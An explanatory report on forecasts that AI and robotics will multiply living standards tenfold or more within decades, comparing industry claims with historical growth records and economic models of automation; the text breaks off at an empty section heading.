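# Forecasts that AI will raise living standards tenfold to a hundredfold within 10 to 20 years, and the case for slower growth

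## What a tenfold or hundredfold rise means in yearly growth

Economists usually measure economic growth by the change in GDP per head, which is the value of what a country produces in a year, adjusted for inflation and divided by its population. In the United States, GDP per head has grown by about 2 percent a year for a century and a half. Some technologists forecast that artificial intelligence (AI) and robots will multiply output or living standards by 10 to 100 within 10 to 20 years. Others forecast a tenfold rise over two decades, and most economists expect far less.

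Much of the disagreement is about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones asks what would happen if machines could do every human task, with robots doing the physical ones. He thinks it "distinctly possible" that growth would speed up, but expects the tasks that machines still can't do to delay the large gains.

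GDP measures output, which is related to living standards but not the same. It counts what a country produces regardless of who receives the income, and it puts no value on free time. Western Europe's GDP per head is only about three quarters of the American level, but *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2015) points out that most of that gap closes once a measure also counts leisure, life expectancy and inequality.

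### Compounding

Forecasters in this debate often express growth as a multiple, meaning how many times larger output per head is at the end of a period than at the start. Statistical agencies publish yearly percentages. Converting between the two has to account for compounding, because each year's percentage increase applies to the original output plus everything earlier years added. An economy that grows 10 percent a year for ten years therefore ends up 2.6 times its original size, rather than double, as adding the percentages would suggest.

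If output per head grows at a rate g for T years, the multiple M is

M = (1 + g)^T, and therefore g = M^(1/T) − 1.

A tenfold rise in 20 years requires growth of 12.2 percent a year, because the twentieth root of 10 is 1.122. The last column of the table shows how long the same rise would take at 1.9 percent a year, the long-run American rate.

| Growth multiple | Period | Yearly growth | Output doubles every | Time needed at 1.9% a year |
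|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100x | 10 years | 58.5% | 1.5 years | 245 years |
| 100x | 20 years | 25.9% | 3 years | 245 years |
| 10x | 10 years | 25.9% | 3 years | 122 years |
| 10x | 20 years | 12.2% | 6 years | 122 years |
| 2x | 15 years | 4.7% | 15 years | 37 years |
| 1.5x | 20 years | 2.0% | 35 years | 21 years |

The figure of 25.9 percent appears twice because a hundredfold rise over 20 years is two tenfold rises of 10 years each. The bottom row starts from the growth rate instead. If growth continues at 2 percent a year, people will be about 50 percent richer in 20 years.

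Macmillan's *Comparing Economies Across Time and Space* sets out a textbook shortcut, the rule of 70, which estimates doubling time in years by dividing 70 by the yearly percentage growth rate. The rule works at 2 percent growth, where it gives 35 years, but at 58.5 percent it gives 1.2 years instead of the correct 1.5, so it is not much use for the upper rows.

Rounding errors also compound. In *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, the economist and columnist Tim Harford (2025) estimated that at 20 percent growth a year, children would grow up to be about 500 times richer than their parents. Thirty years at that rate gives a multiple of 237. Harford treated each decade as three doublings, or a factor of 8, when the factor is 6.2, and over three decades that more than doubles the result. Either number is far outside ordinary experience, which was Harford's point. But a difference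 of a percentage point or two in annual growth, which hardly matters in next year's budget forecast, greatly changes the result over decades.

A tenfold rise over 20 years is the least extreme of the high forecasts, but it would still require growth at more than six times the American rate. Output per head would rise more in those two decades than it did in the United States between 1900 and 2013, when it grew a little over eightfold.

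### The American record

Economists often use the United States to represent the frontier, the group of richest economies at any given time. These countries have few better methods to copy from others, so their growth depends mostly on developing new ones. According to Jones's 2015 survey, American GDP per head rose from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, in 2009 dollars, nearly a 17-fold rise in 144 years. Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas extend the record to 2024 and find growth of about 1.9 percent a year (*Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*).

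The growth rate in this record varies surprisingly little. Among the periods Jones lists, the slowest is 2001 to 2007, at 1.72 percent, and the fastest is 1995 to 2001, at 2.55 percent. During the Great Depression, GDP per head fell by nearly 20 percent in four years, but by 1939 it was passing its earlier peak. A tenfold rise in 20 years would require growth nearly five times as fast as in 1995 to 2001, sustained for more than three times as long.

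In a passage that appears in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones observes that electric power, the combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet do not seem to have changed the long-run growth rate. The blog's author, who is managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, suggests that it may have taken all those inventions just to keep growth at 2 percent. If so, AI could be a very large invention and still only help to maintain that rate. Harford adds that American growth slumped after 1970, even though an economist in the 1960s would have had good arguments for predicting that growth in the leading economies would double. More people were going to university, and computers were helping to design better computers.

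The steadiness is fairly recent, though, and this is the best historical evidence for the high forecasts. For Western Europe and the United States together, Jones reports growth in GDP per head of 0.15 percent a year between 1500 and 1820, 1.24 percent between 1820 and 1900, and 1.94 percent from 1900 to 2006. Somebody extrapolating in 1800 would have missed the industrial era completely. The growth rate rose about 13-fold, a bigger proportional jump than the one from 1.9 to 12.2 percent. So growth has sped up on this scale before, but it took most of two centuries and reached only about 2 percent a year.

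Economists split growth into its sources to see where a faster rate could come from. One part comes from using more labour and capital (machines, buildings, software). The rest comes from total factor productivity, the usual measure of technical progress. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) defines it as an index of output divided by an index of labour and capital combined. Jones finds that American output per hour grew 2.5 percent a year between 1948 and 2013, and attributes 2.0 percentage points of that to total factor productivity. Changes in the workforce, mainly more schooling, contributed 0.3 points, and a rise in capital relative to output contributed only 0.1.

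The official productivity figures look lower, at 0.8 percent in 2025 and 1.0 percent a year since 2019. Part of the difference is that Jones credits technical progress with the growth from extra machinery it leads firms to buy, which is counted separately in the official figures. By either measure, longer schooling and ordinary investment don't bring growth anywhere near 12 percent a year. Technical progress would have to be several times faster than it has ever been, or capital would have to do something new, such as replacing workers entirely.

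Wynne and Derr showed the range of opinion in a single chart of American GDP per head since 1870, with four lines running to 2050. The first continues the trend. In the second, AI adds 0.3 percentage points to yearly productivity growth for a decade, the low end of a range from Goldman Sachs economists. The third rises steeply to represent a benign "singularity", in which AI surpasses human intelligence and machines eventually produce everything. The fourth represents human extinction.

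Wynne and Derr call the two extreme lines hypothetical and see little evidence for putting much weight on either. They find the second line more reasonable, and by 2050 it is only a few thousand dollars above the trend. Growing 0.3 percentage points faster each year for ten years would leave output per head about 3 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. A tenfold rise in 20 years would leave it at nearly seven times the trend level.

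### Fast growth in poorer countries

Growth well above 2 percent a year happens mostly in countries that start out poor. Catch-up growth is fast growth in a poorer country that adopts methods already in use in richer ones, and China is the usual example. World Bank figures in *Constant GDP per capita for China*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data service, FRED, show that the shortest time in which China's GDP per head rose tenfold was 27 years, both from 1980 to 2007 and from 1990 to 2017. That is 8.9 percent a year. In China's best 20 years, from 1991 to 2011, GDP per head multiplied by 6.3.

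*Breaking down China's GDP growth* (2020), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, reports that China's GDP per head grew tenfold in 18 years, from $1,000 in 2001 to $10,000 in 2019. Those figures are not adjusted for inflation. In real terms the rise was 4.3-fold, and higher prices and a stronger yuan account for the rest. A forecast of tenfold "income" can contain the same mistake, so it is worth checking whether the forecast is adjusted for inflation.

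At least one country has managed a tenfold rise in under 20 years. Equatorial Guinea, a small state in Central Africa, discovered large oil reserves in the 1990s. FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for Equatorial Guinea* shows a rise of about 17-fold between 1991 and 2001 and 37-fold by 2008. Growth over the full 17 years averaged about 24 percent a year, close to the 26 percent needed for a hundredfold rise in 20 years. Then oil production declined, and by 2024 GDP per head had dropped 61 percent from its peak.

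Few people would call this a 37-fold rise in living standards. During the boom, Dawn's *Equatorial Guinea prospers after oil discovery but inequalities are flagrant* reported GDP of $16,000 a head in a country where 77 percent of people lived on less than a dollar a day. Public spending on health is still only 0.7 percent of GDP, according to the World Bank's *Country Economic Memorandum report on Equatorial Guinea 2025* (2025). The World Bank's definition of GDP on FRED also makes no deduction for the depletion of oil reserves.

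Guyana, a country of about 800,000 people, is now going through something similar. Oil production began there in December 2019, and FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for Guyana* shows that output per head multiplied by 5.3 in the five years to 2024, and by 8.4 in the 20 years to 2024. Aris (2026), in *Guyana's oil boom has lifted it past the US*, reports that output per head has since passed the American level after adjustment for living costs. Our World in Data's *Guyana's oil-driven economy has seen the world's fastest growth* notes that no official poverty estimates have appeared since production began, so it's hard to tell how much of this growth has reached households.

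These two are extreme cases of a common pattern. *Learning from Double-Digit Growth Experiences* (Werker 2012) counts 33 episodes between 1960 and 2010 in which a country's total GDP grew by at least 10 percent a year for eight years or more. Natural resource exports drove or enabled 17 of them, and nine were at least partly recoveries from conflict, where output rebounds from a very low base. None of the episodes was in the United States. Werker's criterion is also easier to meet than the high forecasts, because total GDP can grow with population even when income per person doesn't.

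In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, Pritchett and Summers (2014) counted 28 episodes of per-head growth above 6 percent a year lasting at least eight years, excluding Equatorial Guinea as an outlier. None averaged as much as 10 percent a year, and a tenfold rise in 20 years requires 12.2 percent. The median episode lasted nine years, after which growth fell to a median of 2.1 percent, close to the world average. The longest was China's, which began in 1977 and was still going when the data ended in 2010.

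Even the best of these cases is weak evidence about the United States, Germany or Japan today. A poor country can buy machines that already exist, copy factories that already work and move farmers into them. It has more to copy the further behind it starts. Jones shows that among countries that belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, in 1970, the ones that were poorer in 1960, such as Japan, Portugal and Greece, grew fast over the next half century, while Switzerland, Norway and the United States grew slowly. Starting income alone accounts for about 75 percent of the variation in their growth rates. But poor countries do not always grow fast. The pattern does not hold in a wider sample of 100 countries, 14 of which were poorer in 2011 than in 1960. China's growth has slowed as well, to about 5.5 percent a year between 2014 and 2024.

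For a frontier economy to grow at Chinese rates, AI would have to produce new methods as quickly as China could import existing ones, and firms would have to adopt them just as quickly. China's task was easier because the methods were already proven abroad, and its best 20 years of growth still fell more than a third short of a tenfold rise. However, China relied on human workers, who had to grow up and go to school before they could work in factories. The high forecasts assume that machines can replace human workers and that robots can be built much faster than people can be trained.

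## Who forecasts what

The highest forecasts come from Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and SpaceX, a rocket company that has merged with his AI company, xAI. Tesla is also developing a humanoid robot called Optimus, and most of Musk's figures depend on robots as well as software. Between November 2025 and September 2026, he gave figures for AI's economic effect at least five times. The figures range from 4 percent growth to a hundredfold rise and cover different places and periods.

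### Musk's forecasts

At Tesla's shareholder meeting in November 2025, Musk told investors that AI and robotics could "increase the global economy by a factor of 10 or maybe 100". He added that there was no obvious limit, according to Molla's *The wildest stuff Elon Musk said at Tesla's shareholder meeting*. He said this would be possible "at a certain point" but gave no date, so the statement doesn't imply any particular growth rate.

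The following month, on 24 December 2025, he wrote on X that "double-digit growth is coming within 12 to 18 months." The cryptocurrency news site ForkLog took the post to be about American GDP. He added that triple-digit growth, which means the economy at least doubles every year, was possible in about five years if "applied intelligence" is a proxy for economic growth. That condition holds only if output rises in step with the amount of thinking that machines do, and shortages of electricity, factories or anything else don't hold it back.

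At the Abundance Summit in March 2026, a conference run by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, Musk forecast an economy more than 10 times its current size in 10 years (transcript in Moonshots with Peter Diamandis, *Elon Musk*, 2026). He called this "a fairly comfortable prediction", barring something like a third world war. It is the clearest of the high forecasts because it has both a number and a period, although he didn't specify which economy he meant. Growing tenfold in 10 years requires growth of 25.9 percent a year.

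Musk said the tenfold rise would come "if current trends continue". He must have meant trends in AI and robotics, because the world economy has been growing by about 3 percent a year, and ten more years of that would make it only about a third larger. His condition doesn't specify how quickly progress in AI and robotics would raise output. Diamandis posted a clip of the conversation in June, and *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being relevant’* (Rogelberg, 2026) described the conversation as recent, so the same remarks can look like two separate forecasts.

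In July Musk told The Economist that by 2036 AI and robots would produce so much that money would become irrelevant, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*. He reasoned that people want money only to buy goods and services, and that there would be more of both than anyone could consume. This is hard to reconcile with his guess at the March summit that an economy a thousand times the present size would probably have satisfied every want people can think of. A tenfold economy in 2036 would be a hundredth of that size. To grow a thousandfold by then, output would have to double every year for ten years.

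### Is "20 to 30 percent" a yearly rate?

On 1 September 2026 Musk spoke by video to G20 ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Bernama's *Musk Forecasts AI To Boost Global Economy By 20-30 Pct* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "will probably increase the global economy by 20 to 30 per cent". He called this a rough estimate and put the increase at $20 trillion to $30 trillion per year.

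This could mean that AI makes the economy grow by 20 to 30 percent every year, in which case output will be 6 to 14 times larger after ten years. It could also mean a one-time gain of 20 to 30 percent spread over ten years, which would add only about 2 to 3 percentage points to yearly growth.

News reports differ on which he meant. The South Korean newspaper Financial News (2026) says AI would enlarge the world economy by 20 to 30 percent "annually". The News International's *Elon Musk’s 2027 AI forecast* (2026) describes the $20 trillion to $30 trillion as additional annual output, which would be a one-time increase.

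The quotation fits a one-time gain better than growth of 25 percent every year. GDP is an amount per year, so a permanent increase of $20 trillion to $30 trillion "per year" is the ordinary way to describe an economy of about $100 trillion becoming 20 to 30 percent larger. With 25 percent growth every year, the increase would be $25 trillion only in the first year, and by the tenth, annual output would be more than $800 trillion above where it started. The yearly reading has some support, because ten years of 25 percent growth would multiply output by 9.3, close to the tenfold rise Musk had forecast in March.

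The rest of the speech also suggests that Musk meant a one-time gain. He treated robots as a separate and much larger effect, predicting more than a billion humanoid robots within ten years, each at least five times as productive as a person. If he expected AI software alone to multiply the economy by 6 to 14 in a decade, he would have had little reason to treat the robots' effect as much larger.

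Two accounts of the same Musk speech differ on how much growth robots would add. The Standard's *Elon Musk says AI will add US30 trillion to global economy* reports that growth "could be even 10 times more" with robots. Ten times a gain of 20 to 30 percent is a gain of 200 to 300 percent, which would make the economy three to four times its present size. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект і робототехніка* (2026) reports that the whole world economy would grow tenfold or more. The Ukrainian version agrees with what Musk said in March, so it is probably closer to what he meant. On that reading, software would multiply the economy by about 1.2 to 1.3, and robots would account for nearly all the rest of the growth.

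Musk made his most modest forecast later in September, when he wrote on X that AI could double American growth to 4 percent in 2027, "maybe even more". According to The News International, he didn't explain how he got the figure. Federal Reserve officials' median forecast was 2.4 percent, and the economy had grown at an annual rate of 1.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

A forecast of 4 percent growth for 2027 doesn't fit well with the December 2025 post, which predicted double-digit growth by the middle of 2027 at the latest. It can still fit with a tenfold rise by 2036, but if the American economy grows 2 percent in 2026 and 4 percent in 2027, it will need to average about 32 percent a year for the following eight years. Musk's figures are therefore mostly compatible if almost all the growth comes late in the period, once robots are numerous. In that case, slow growth in 2026 or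 2027 would be only weak evidence against the ten-year forecast.

### Other forecasts from the AI industry

In this debate, "explosive growth" means growth of the world economy by 30 percent a year or more. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" that the decade ahead could bring growth of "30%/year and beyond", as quoted in OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*. At 30 percent a year, the economy would grow nearly 14-fold in ten years and 190-fold in twenty. Aschenbrenner described this growth rate as possible and gave no probability with it.

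Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, advised people in a widely shared post to start "pricing in economic doublings" when they think about the 2030s. Musk endorsed the post. OODA Loop takes it to mean growth of 100 percent a year, which would make the economy about 1,000 times larger after a decade. But Douglas didn't say how long each doubling would take. The plural implies at least two doublings, which would require growth of at least about 15 percent a year if they all fall within the decade.

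Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and an early investor in OpenAI, comes closer to forecasting a tenfold rise by a specific date. In Fortune's *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts how awesome life could be* (2026), he said that by 2040 an income of $30,000, and maybe only $10,000, will buy much more than $100,000 does today. If $10,000 is enough, each dollar will buy at least ten times as much. For someone whose income in dollars stays the same, living standards would then rise by about 18 percent a year for 14 years. If it takes $30,000, they would rise by about 9 percent a year.

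But Khosla said that most of the $15 trillion a year that labour accounts for in American GDP will go away. A family whose income drops from $100,000 to $10,000 while prices fall by 90 percent is no better off than before. Whether cheap goods would make people ten times richer therefore depends on what replaces their wages, and Khosla leaves that to governments. When Musk predicted that money won't matter in 2036, Khosla replied that this would be true "only if the politics permits this great abundance".

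Khosla also said he doesn't expect dramatically higher GDP, because prices will be falling. That is a fair point about GDP in current dollars, but inflation-adjusted GDP is meant to correct for falling prices and would rise steeply if people bought many times more goods.

In 2025 Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, forecast "radical abundance, a kind of golden era" if everything goes well, as Burleigh (2025) reports in *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years*. He expects it to begin around 2030, after AI has helped to cure diseases and find new sources of energy. He gave no growth figure, and many different growth rates would fit his description.

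All of these forecasters have a financial interest in AI. Rogelberg puts Musk's fortune at more than $1.1 trillion and reports that Musk wants the Optimus robot to provide 80 percent of Tesla's value, although its production has been delayed several times. Shareholders had just awarded Musk a pay package worth up to $1 trillion when he promised them a factor of 10 or 100. At the G20 he argued that governments should allow new technologies by default. Aschenbrenner runs an investment fund that bets on AI, and Douglas and Hassabis work for companies that sell it.

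These interests are a reason to give little weight to a number that comes without a calculation, as Musk's usually do. They don't show that the forecasts are wrong. Someone who sincerely expects AI to transform the economy has good reason to invest in it or work on it, so the belief may have come first. Musk's dates deserve particular caution. Lichtenberg quotes an online commenter who thinks Musk is often right in the end, but 10 to 15 years early. If a tenfold rise forecast to take 10 years took 25, it would require growth of only 9.6 percent a year.

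### Where "tenfold in two decades" comes from

A more moderate view is that AI will raise living standards tenfold over 20 years, or by about 12 percent a year. No prominent forecaster seems to have stated it in those terms. The closest is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who, according to OODA Loop, thinks AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. Over 20 years, 10 percent growth gives a 6.7-fold rise and 15 percent gives a 16.4-fold rise. At those rates, a tenfold rise would take between 16 and 24 years.

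The tenfold-in-two-decades estimate is therefore an inference from Amodei's growth rates. It assumes that growth reaches those rates almost immediately and stays there for 20 years, an assumption that is not in OODA Loop's account of them. If growth instead stays at 2 percent for five years while companies build the machines and learn to use them, and then runs at 12.5 percent for the other 15, the multiple is about 6.5. If growth of 10 to 15 percent lasts only a decade, the multiple is between 2.6 and 4. Like the others, Amodei also has a financial interest, since Anthropic's revenue depends on how useful businesses expect AI to be.

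Another tenfold figure, easily confused with this one, comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell was describing the value of raising everyone in the world to the living standard of a rich country. *Benefits of AGI* presents the same calculation without naming him. It compares a tenfold increase in world GDP to all the growth between 1820 and 2010 and values the increase at about $13,500 trillion.

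The $13,500 trillion in that calculation is a present value, meaning the worth today of a stream of future income, with each later year counting for 5 percent less. It corresponds to an extra $675 trillion a year for ever, which is what the world would gain if annual output rose tenfold overnight from $75 trillion, roughly its level in the mid-2010s, and stayed there. The calculation estimates the size of the gain but does not predict when, or whether, it will happen. Most of the gain would go to poorer countries as they caught up with rich ones, so the average American would not become ten times richer.

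Some academic forecasts fall between Amodei's and those of the more cautious economists. In 2026, Wachter and Wachter, one a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania and the other at the investment firm Point72, estimated that long-term growth with AI will be about 7 percent a year in expectation, "but with substantial risk". That figure is an average over possible futures, weighted by their probabilities, so 7 percent isn't necessarily the most likely outcome. Twenty years of growth at that rate would multiply output by 3.9.

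### Economists and AI insiders

Economist Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) collects forecasts of AI's effect on growth over roughly the next decade. Most economists expect AI to add 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points to yearly growth, while most AI insiders expect it to add 3 to 30. In May 2026, AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* found that published forecasts still ranged widely, with added growth of 0.1 to 30 percent a year.

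Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is near the bottom of the range, with a 2024 estimate that works out at about 0.07 percentage points a year. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects 0.15 points. The OECD's estimates for the United States and similar countries run from 0.25 to 1.3 points, and the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimates 1.5, the top of the usual range. These figures are not strictly comparable, because Acemoglu's is for total factor productivity, while Goldman's is for output per worker and covers a decade that begins only after businesses have widely adopted AI.

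The table puts the main forecasts on one scale by assuming that each growth rate lasts for the whole period, which most of the forecasters didn't claim. The rows for economists add their figures to the long-run American rate of 1.9 percent. The row for Korinek and Suh, two economists in Cunningham's collection, shows their calculation for a scenario in which machines take over all work within 20 years.

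| Forecast | Yearly growth | Multiple after 10 years | Multiple after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 30% | 13.8x | 190x |
| Musk, March 2026 | 25.9% | 10x | 100x |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation | 18% | 5.2x | 27x |
| Amodei | 10–15% | 2.6–4.0x | 6.7–16.4x |
| Wachter and Wachter | 7% | 2.0x | 3.9x |
| Most economists, upper end | 3.4% | 1.4x | 2.0x |
| Most economists, lower end | 2.0% | 1.2x | 1.5x |

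The upper end of the economists' range would only double living standards in 20 years. The lower end of the insiders' range adds 3 points to 1.9 percent growth, which would multiply living standards by 2.6 over the same period. An AI insider can therefore be far more optimistic than most economists and still expect much less than a tenfold rise.

Both groups have exceptions. Among economists, Korinek and Suh's figure of 18 percent annual growth would produce more than a tenfold rise in 20 years. In 2023, Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek described a scenario in which output nearly doubles over 20 years, with AI adding about 2.8 percentage points to annual growth in the first decade. The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, assumed 1.5 points of extra annual productivity growth, but in its model the gains spread between industries and left GDP almost 30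 percent higher after ten years, equivalent to more than 2.5 points a year.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, said in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expected AI to continue the existing growth trend of about 2 percent a year. In his view, computers and earlier kinds of automation also contributed to that growth without changing its rate.

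Ege Erdil was the lead author of a model from the research group Epoch AI that, under its standard settings, produces growth of 30 percent a year by 2035, the highest number in the published collection. Cunningham quotes him as saying that he doesn't personally predict an average of 30 percent for the United States over the next ten years, because he expects such growth to take longer and isn't certain that the model is right. As a group, employees of AI companies may make less extreme forecasts than their best-known colleagues. In the survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, their median forecast for American growth was 2.5 percent, the same as that of academic economists.

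Much of the gap between the two groups comes from what they assume AI will be able to do. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) compared high and low forecasts and found that AI researchers generally expect AGI, while most economists don't. The low estimates they examined were based only on the abilities of models such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. AI has improved greatly since then, so those estimates probably leave out much of what current systems can do. But the economists who forecast high growth mostly do so by assuming that AGI arrives. Korinek and Suh's 18 percent depends on full automation. In another of their scenarios, some tasks always remain too complex for machines, and growth does not take off.

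## Replacing workers with machines

Extra machines make workers more productive, but each one adds less than the one before because the number of workers to use them is limited. A builder with an excavator digs far more than one with a shovel, but a second excavator is little use to a builder already driving one. Economists often approximate this by assuming that output per worker is proportional to the cube root of capital per worker. Doubling the machines per worker then raises output per worker by 26 percent, and a tenfold rise takes a thousand times as many machines.

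Growth from investment alone therefore stops. Suppose a country invests 25 percent of its output, has three dollars of capital for every dollar of yearly output, and loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year. As capital grows, replacing worn-out machines takes a rising share of output, until it takes the whole 25 percent. Without new technology, output per worker would level off about 29 percent higher than where it started.

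If machines can do the workers' jobs, the number of workers no longer limits how much extra machines can produce. An excavator that drives itself doesn't need a driver, so a second one adds as much output as the first. Twice as many machines would produce twice as much.

### Growth when machines do everything

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, work out how fast such an economy grows. Output depends only on the amount of capital, and in the long run the yearly growth rate g is

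g = sA − δ,

where s is the share of output that people save and invest, A is the output that each dollar of capital produces in a year, and δ is the share of capital that wears out. With the figures above, growth is 0.25 × 0.333 − 0.05, or 3.3 percent a year. That is faster than the long-run American rate of 1.9 percent, and it needs no further inventions once machines have replaced the workers. But a tenfold rise would still take 70 years.

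Even with full automation, therefore, the high forecasts require either that each dollar of capital produce much more than it does now or that people invest a much larger share of their income. The table shows how much output per dollar of capital each forecast requires, compared with about 0.33 today.

| Growth multiple | Yearly growth | Output per dollar of capital, saving 25% | Output per dollar of capital, saving 50% |
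|---|---|---|---|
| 10x in 20 years | 12.2% | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| 10x in 10 years | 25.9% | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| 100x in 10 years | 58.5% | 2.54 | 1.27 |

At an output-to-capital ratio of 0.69, $100,000 of capital would produce $69,000 of output a year, about twice as much as now. That capital includes the robot and the buildings and power supply it needs. A tenfold rise in ten years would require nearly four times today's output per dollar of capital.

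The ratio rises if machines become cheaper or if each one does more work. Robots and computer chips may wear out faster than today's capital, much of which is buildings. If most capital lasted about five years, depreciation would be closer to 20 percent a year. A tenfold rise in 20 years would then need a ratio of 1.3 at a saving rate of 25 percent.

The last column shows that saving half of output would nearly be enough for a tenfold rise in 20 years, even at today's ratio. Korinek and Suh's forecast of 18 percent growth depends on a similarly high saving rate. They assume that each year a dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output and 10 percent of capital wears out. Households in the model choose to save 56 percent of output because returns are so high. If they saved 25 percent, the same fully automated economy would grow by only 2.5 percent a year.

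People might well save more if returns were that high, especially if most income went to wealthy owners of capital, who already save a lot. But 56 percent is far above the 20 percent or so that is normal in Western countries. Saving that much would also mean that people at first consumed a much smaller share of output, so living standards would rise later than output.

Korinek and Suh's 18 percent growth rate also applies only after growth has taken off. In the slower of their two AGI scenarios, it takes 20 years before machines can do every task, and in the faster one it takes five. Growth takes off somewhat before full automation, once there are enough displaced workers to do all the remaining tasks. In the slower scenario, output would therefore rise less over the first 20 years than the 27-fold increase that 18 percent annual growth from the start would produce.

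They also find that growth eventually stagnates if production needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals, though that could take a long time. In their example, this fixed input has a weight of 10 percent in production, so ten times as much of everything else still raises output about eightfold. Growth would slow sooner if other inputs could not replace the fixed one as easily.

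### The price of a machine worker

The economist Robin Hanson modelled an economy in which machines replace workers in his 2001 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, when few economists were studying the subject. In his model, people do all the work while computers are expensive, and firms switch to machine workers once these become cheap enough. World growth then rises from 4.3 percent a year to 45 percent, and output doubles every 18 months. If people keep a small share of the jobs because customers prefer a human, output doubles every 27 months instead.

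Nearly all of this acceleration comes from the assumption that the price of computers halves every two years. With a constant computer price, Hanson's equation gives growth of 4.3 percent a year after machines take over, the same as before. If prices halve every ten years, growth is about 12.5 percent, enough for a roughly tenfold rise in two decades. Robots need motors, gears and steel as well as computers, and there is less reason to expect these to get cheaper as quickly as computing did. Hanson also assumed that machines never wear out and that firms can build them instantly.

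Hanson mentioned an earlier projection he had made from the history of world growth. Its median prediction was that around 2025 the economy would start doubling every one or two years. That hasn't happened, although he warned that the projection was very uncertain.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculated how cheap an AI worker would have to be. They took a standard model of production, fitted it to the American economy, and let investors buy AI workers as well as ordinary capital. Growth in the model exceeds 30 percent a year if the cost of an AI worker, c, satisfies

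c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7).

With a saving rate of 20 percent, the limit is about $15,000 per worker.

Their estimate of the actual cost happens to be about the same. Their best guess is that the human brain performs 10^15 calculations per second, and hardware with that much computing power cost about $15,000 at the time.

This result is sensitive to the guess about how much computing it takes to match a person's brain. If it takes ten times as much, an AI worker costs $150,000, and growth in the model falls to 6 percent a year at most. Erdil and Besiroglu also assume that AI software is as efficient as the brain, and they don't include the cost of a robot body. In other ways they are cautious, assuming that hardware gets no cheaper and that an AI worker is only as productive as the average American. They also find that growth falls only slightly if there is a delay of a few years between investing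 the money and having the workers.

"Explosive Growth from AI Automation: A Review of the Arguments" considers nine objections, including regulation and scarce land and energy, and estimates about an even chance that widespread automation, followed by explosive growth, will happen by the end of this century. Someone could accept that estimate and still think a tenfold rise in living standards by 2036 is very unlikely.

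### Automation in stages

These calculations mostly describe an economy in which machines can already do the work. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the transition to that economy. In it, investment pays for chips and for research that makes hardware and software more efficient. More computing power lets AI do more tasks, which raises output, and part of the extra output is invested in AI. Adding capacity costs more the faster it is done.

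Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, under the model's standard settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year requires AI to automate about 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

The same settings produce growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. Erdil, the model's lead author, also doubts its highest numbers. A large part of the problem is investment, because the best amount for the world to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion in the simulation, about a quarter of world output. OpenAI's Stargate, the largest project that Potlogea and Ho mention, had commitments of $500 billion.

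Potlogea and Ho argue that such spending could make sense, because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year and full automation would capture much of that. They take the gap between this spending and actual investment partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI. But investors have a strong incentive to seek profits this large, so the gap is also evidence that the model leaves out something they know about. Either way, the world did not invest $25 trillion in 2025, so we can't expect the fast growth in 2027 that the model derives from that investment.

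Potlogea and Ho also ran a more cautious version of their model, in which investors doubt that AI will ever automate more than 30 percent of tasks, AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, and workers who lose their tasks don't move to others. Growth still reaches 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation. The 12 percent figure is the model's most useful result for the forecast of a tenfold rise in two decades, because that forecast requires the same growth rate.

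Even the cautious version probably makes automation too easy. *GATE* distinguishes tasks such as plumbing and accounting only by how much computing they require. It doesn't model robots separately, and it represents shortages of electricity and chip factories only by making faster expansion cost more. It also leaves out the time businesses need to adopt a technology once it works. However, the model also assumes that AI doesn't speed up invention outside computing, which lowers its growth forecasts.

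AI may also lack the data to learn some jobs. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which AI learns each task from records of people and machines doing it. A surgical robot learns little from financial records, so enough useful data for some tasks takes a long time to accumulate. If the amount of capital is fixed, the share of tasks done by people shrinks more and more slowly. For example, if it halves between year 10 and year 20, it takes until about year 40 to halve again. People keep these tasks because they do them at lower cost, even when a machine could do them.

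When Farboodi and colleagues let investors add capital in their model, growth explodes after a finite time. Scarce data can therefore delay fast growth for a long time but doesn't prevent it. They don't give a date, so the result is compatible with both the high forecasts and much slower ones.

### Machines that build machines

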